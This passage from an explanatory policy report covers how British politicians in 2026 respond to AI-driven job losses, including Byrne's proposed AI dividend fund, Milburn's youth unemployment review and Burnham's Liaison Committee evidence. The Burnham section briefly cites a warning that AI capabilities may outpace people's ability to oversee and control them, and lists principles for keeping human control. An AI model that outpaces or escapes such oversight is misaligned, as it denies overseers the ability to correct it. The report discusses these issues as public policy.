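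Jones said the government should make the transition to AI "pro-worker". He did not want to "turn AI off", because he thought Britain would fall behind other countries. He also did not want to leave the matter to the market and risk repeating the damage that the decline of heavy industry did to many towns. He worried about mid-career staff as well as beginners, and said some businesses were considering replacing people who had 10 to 15 years' experience with younger, cheaper workers who were better at using AI. If that became common, programmes aimed at the under-25s would miss many of the people who needed help.

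Kendall published her own article on the same day. She wrote that the public debate had "understandably" focused on existential risk, but that AI's effect on jobs was "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern". She expected some jobs to decline and others to "disappear altogether". She had conceded this in January with less emphasis. Her hopeful examples were largely unchanged.

She also wanted every department to have a named AI minister who would explain what the technology meant for its work and produce a strategy. This could be useful at DWP, where the minister would have to say publicly how AI might affect the number of people claiming benefits. Lord Pitkeathley had tried to get roughly that from Kendall's own government in February, without success.

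Both had helped run the government whose preparations now looked thin, and Kendall had led on AI for its last ten months. Either may have argued privately for more preparation, though.

When he was appointed, Narayan wrote of "real risks" for jobs, according to the University of Salford's *Expert comment* (2026). But by 1 October he was complaining of too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported. He wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism".

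The two remarks are compatible. "Doomer" usually means someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, so he may not have been thinking of people worried about redundancies. Someone can also take job losses seriously while rejecting the most frightening forecasts. But ministers can take a middle position in how they talk about AI without settling what displaced workers should receive.

### Liam Byrne's dividend fund

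The most developed new idea for sharing the gains came from Liam Byrne, a Labour backbencher who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposed expanding the Sovereign AI fund into a permanent, publicly owned National AI Dividend Fund.

The fund would take a share of a private company's profits when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets helped generate them. Grid connections are one of his examples of what the state can offer. He noted that Microsoft and similar firms had been offered connection dates as late as 2033. If, for example, the government could get a data centre connected in 2028 instead, the owner would gain five years of income, and the state could ask for a stake in return.

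Like Stockwood's Lincolnshire First Fund, it would give the public a stake from the beginning. The timing helps because a company is easier to bargain with while it still needs something. But if the terms are too harsh, the company can build in another country.

Byrne's main reason was trust. In the United States, both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas had called for a halt to new data centres, and Byrne feared a similar reaction in Britain. He cited a May poll by the Policy Institute at King's College London, in which 69% of the public were worried about the economic consequences of AI job losses. In the same poll, 65% thought the benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly.

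He wanted employers to adopt AI faster, and thought they would struggle to if their workers resisted. The fund is therefore partly a way to win support for a change that will put some people out of work. That is a respectable aim, but it means the fund should be judged partly on whether those people gain from it.

A fund would take a long time to pay people much money. If the existing £500 million Sovereign AI fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would pay £20 million. That is 35p for each person aged 16 or over, or £100 a week for fewer than 4,000 displaced workers. At that rate, the fund would need to be worth about £140 billion to give everyone aged 16 or over even £100 a year.

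The fund would also miss the profits on AI systems that run abroad, because their suppliers need no British land or electricity, which leaves the state little to bargain with. It could be a good long-term investment, but Britain would still need another way to help people who lost their jobs in the next few years.

### Alan Milburn's review of youth unemployment

Alan Milburn, a former Labour health secretary, reviewed why so many young people were neither working nor studying. Lord Palmer of Childs Hill, a Liberal Democrat peer, summarised Milburn's early findings in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). About a million young people were in this position, the most for 12 years, and without further action the share could reach one in six within five years. Lord Palmer complained that the government's youth jobs grant would reach only 60,000 people over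 three years. He blamed higher national insurance contributions for the shortage of entry-level work and did not mention AI in that part of his speech.

In his article *What's Plan B?* (2026), the policy writer Sam Freedman says Milburn's later report assumes that the economy will have plenty of jobs for young people to fill. Milburn acknowledged that AI could have a large effect, but the report contains no alternative plan if it does. Kendall made the same criticism.

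The assumption matters because most help for unemployed young people works by making them easier to hire. Suppose a 19-year-old who left school with few qualifications gets a mentor, treatment for anxiety and a work placement. She is a much better candidate for an office job, but if the office has stopped recruiting juniors, she will still be out of work or get a job that another applicant would otherwise have had.

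For now the assumption is defensible. Employers still had vacancies to fill in the autumn, and new ones appear as people change jobs. Many of the young people Milburn studied would also be looking for work in shops, kitchens and care homes, where AI had replaced few people, so his recommendations could help them even if law firms stopped hiring trainees.

Freedman's case for a second plan depends on what may happen next. He cited a Stanford University study of American payroll records, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that in less exposed occupations. The effect is larger than researchers had found in British job adverts, and it comes from records of people in work. But the data are American, and the exposed occupations might have fallen behind for reasons other than AI.

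He also pointed to scenarios for 2030 that the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published in the summer. In one of them, only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work, and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Freedman thought this entirely plausible if AI kept improving at its present rate and companies adopted it fairly quickly. He guessed that youth unemployment could then reach 30% to 40%, about double the 2026 rate or more.

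Freedman accepted that the scenario might never happen. But its publication made it harder for ministers to justify having no plan by saying that a future with far too few jobs was too remote to consider, because the government's own scientists had described one.

### Burnham's evidence of 30 November

Burnham made his most important statement on AI at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, a group of House of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister a few times a year. He began with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous Friday, in which he said the attackers had used AI tools (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

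Benefit payments were continuing, and he said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. But DWP had taken services offline as a precaution, so people, including anyone who had lost a job that week, could not use its website to make a new claim.

Byrne then asked how the government would respond to AI companies that were using AI to improve AI. Burnham quoted a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It warned that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it described this as highly uncertain. He called for "a new conversation" and proposed four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published with the rest of their exchange:

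1. People must keep control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers must tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

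Burnham planned to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend, and after the session he sent a two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

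The announcement was about safety and human control. Downing Street's account mentions jobs only once, when Burnham says that AI can help to "create good jobs", and includes no measure for people who lose their jobs. Sounding much like Starmer, Burnham also told the committee that AI could bring "huge societal gains" in areas such as health research and productivity.

His four principles would do little for displaced workers even if every country adopted them. An AI system can be safe, open to inspection and entirely under its owner's control, and still handle insurance claims more cheaply than the woman in Norwich. Better control might even lead insurers to replace her sooner, because they are more likely to trust a system that does what they want.

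The warning about speed also matters for jobs, because if AI companies can use AI to build much better systems, employers will be able to buy them sooner, and waiting for proof of job losses becomes riskier. Burnham found the evidence serious enough to change his position on safety, and the same evidence strengthens Lord Pitkeathley's case for testing the government's plans against rapid job losses.

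Spending in the Budget reflected the same priorities. The Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, more than 20 times the extra £23 million for research into AI's economic effects. The comparison doesn't prove that either sum is wrong, because they pay for very different things and defending hospitals is expensive. None of this money was for the incomes of displaced workers.

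Freedman quotes Burnham as telling the committee that four months earlier he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet, and that he was now "extremely relieved" he had.

### The ten-year plan

Burnham's next large opportunity to address job losses was a ten-year plan, which he promised in his first speech as prime minister and said would set out "where we all want Britain to be". According to Gopal (2026), in *The Lead Untangles*, the plan was supposed to reverse the wrong turns Burnham thought Britain had taken in the 1980s by centralising political power and privatising economic power. Some critics already feared that it would be less ambitious than he had promised.

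PoliticsHome's *PM Confirms His Ten-Year Plan Will Be Published Before Christmas* (2026) reported that Burnham confirmed the timing of his ten-year plan in November. The plan was still unpublished in early December, and the government does not appear to have said what it would contain on AI and jobs. Kendall wanted AI to be the "golden thread" running through both the plan and the next Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets.

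The Spending Review may matter more to displaced workers than a ten-year plan. The government can promise them support in a plan, but DWP can't pay a new benefit until the Treasury funds it.
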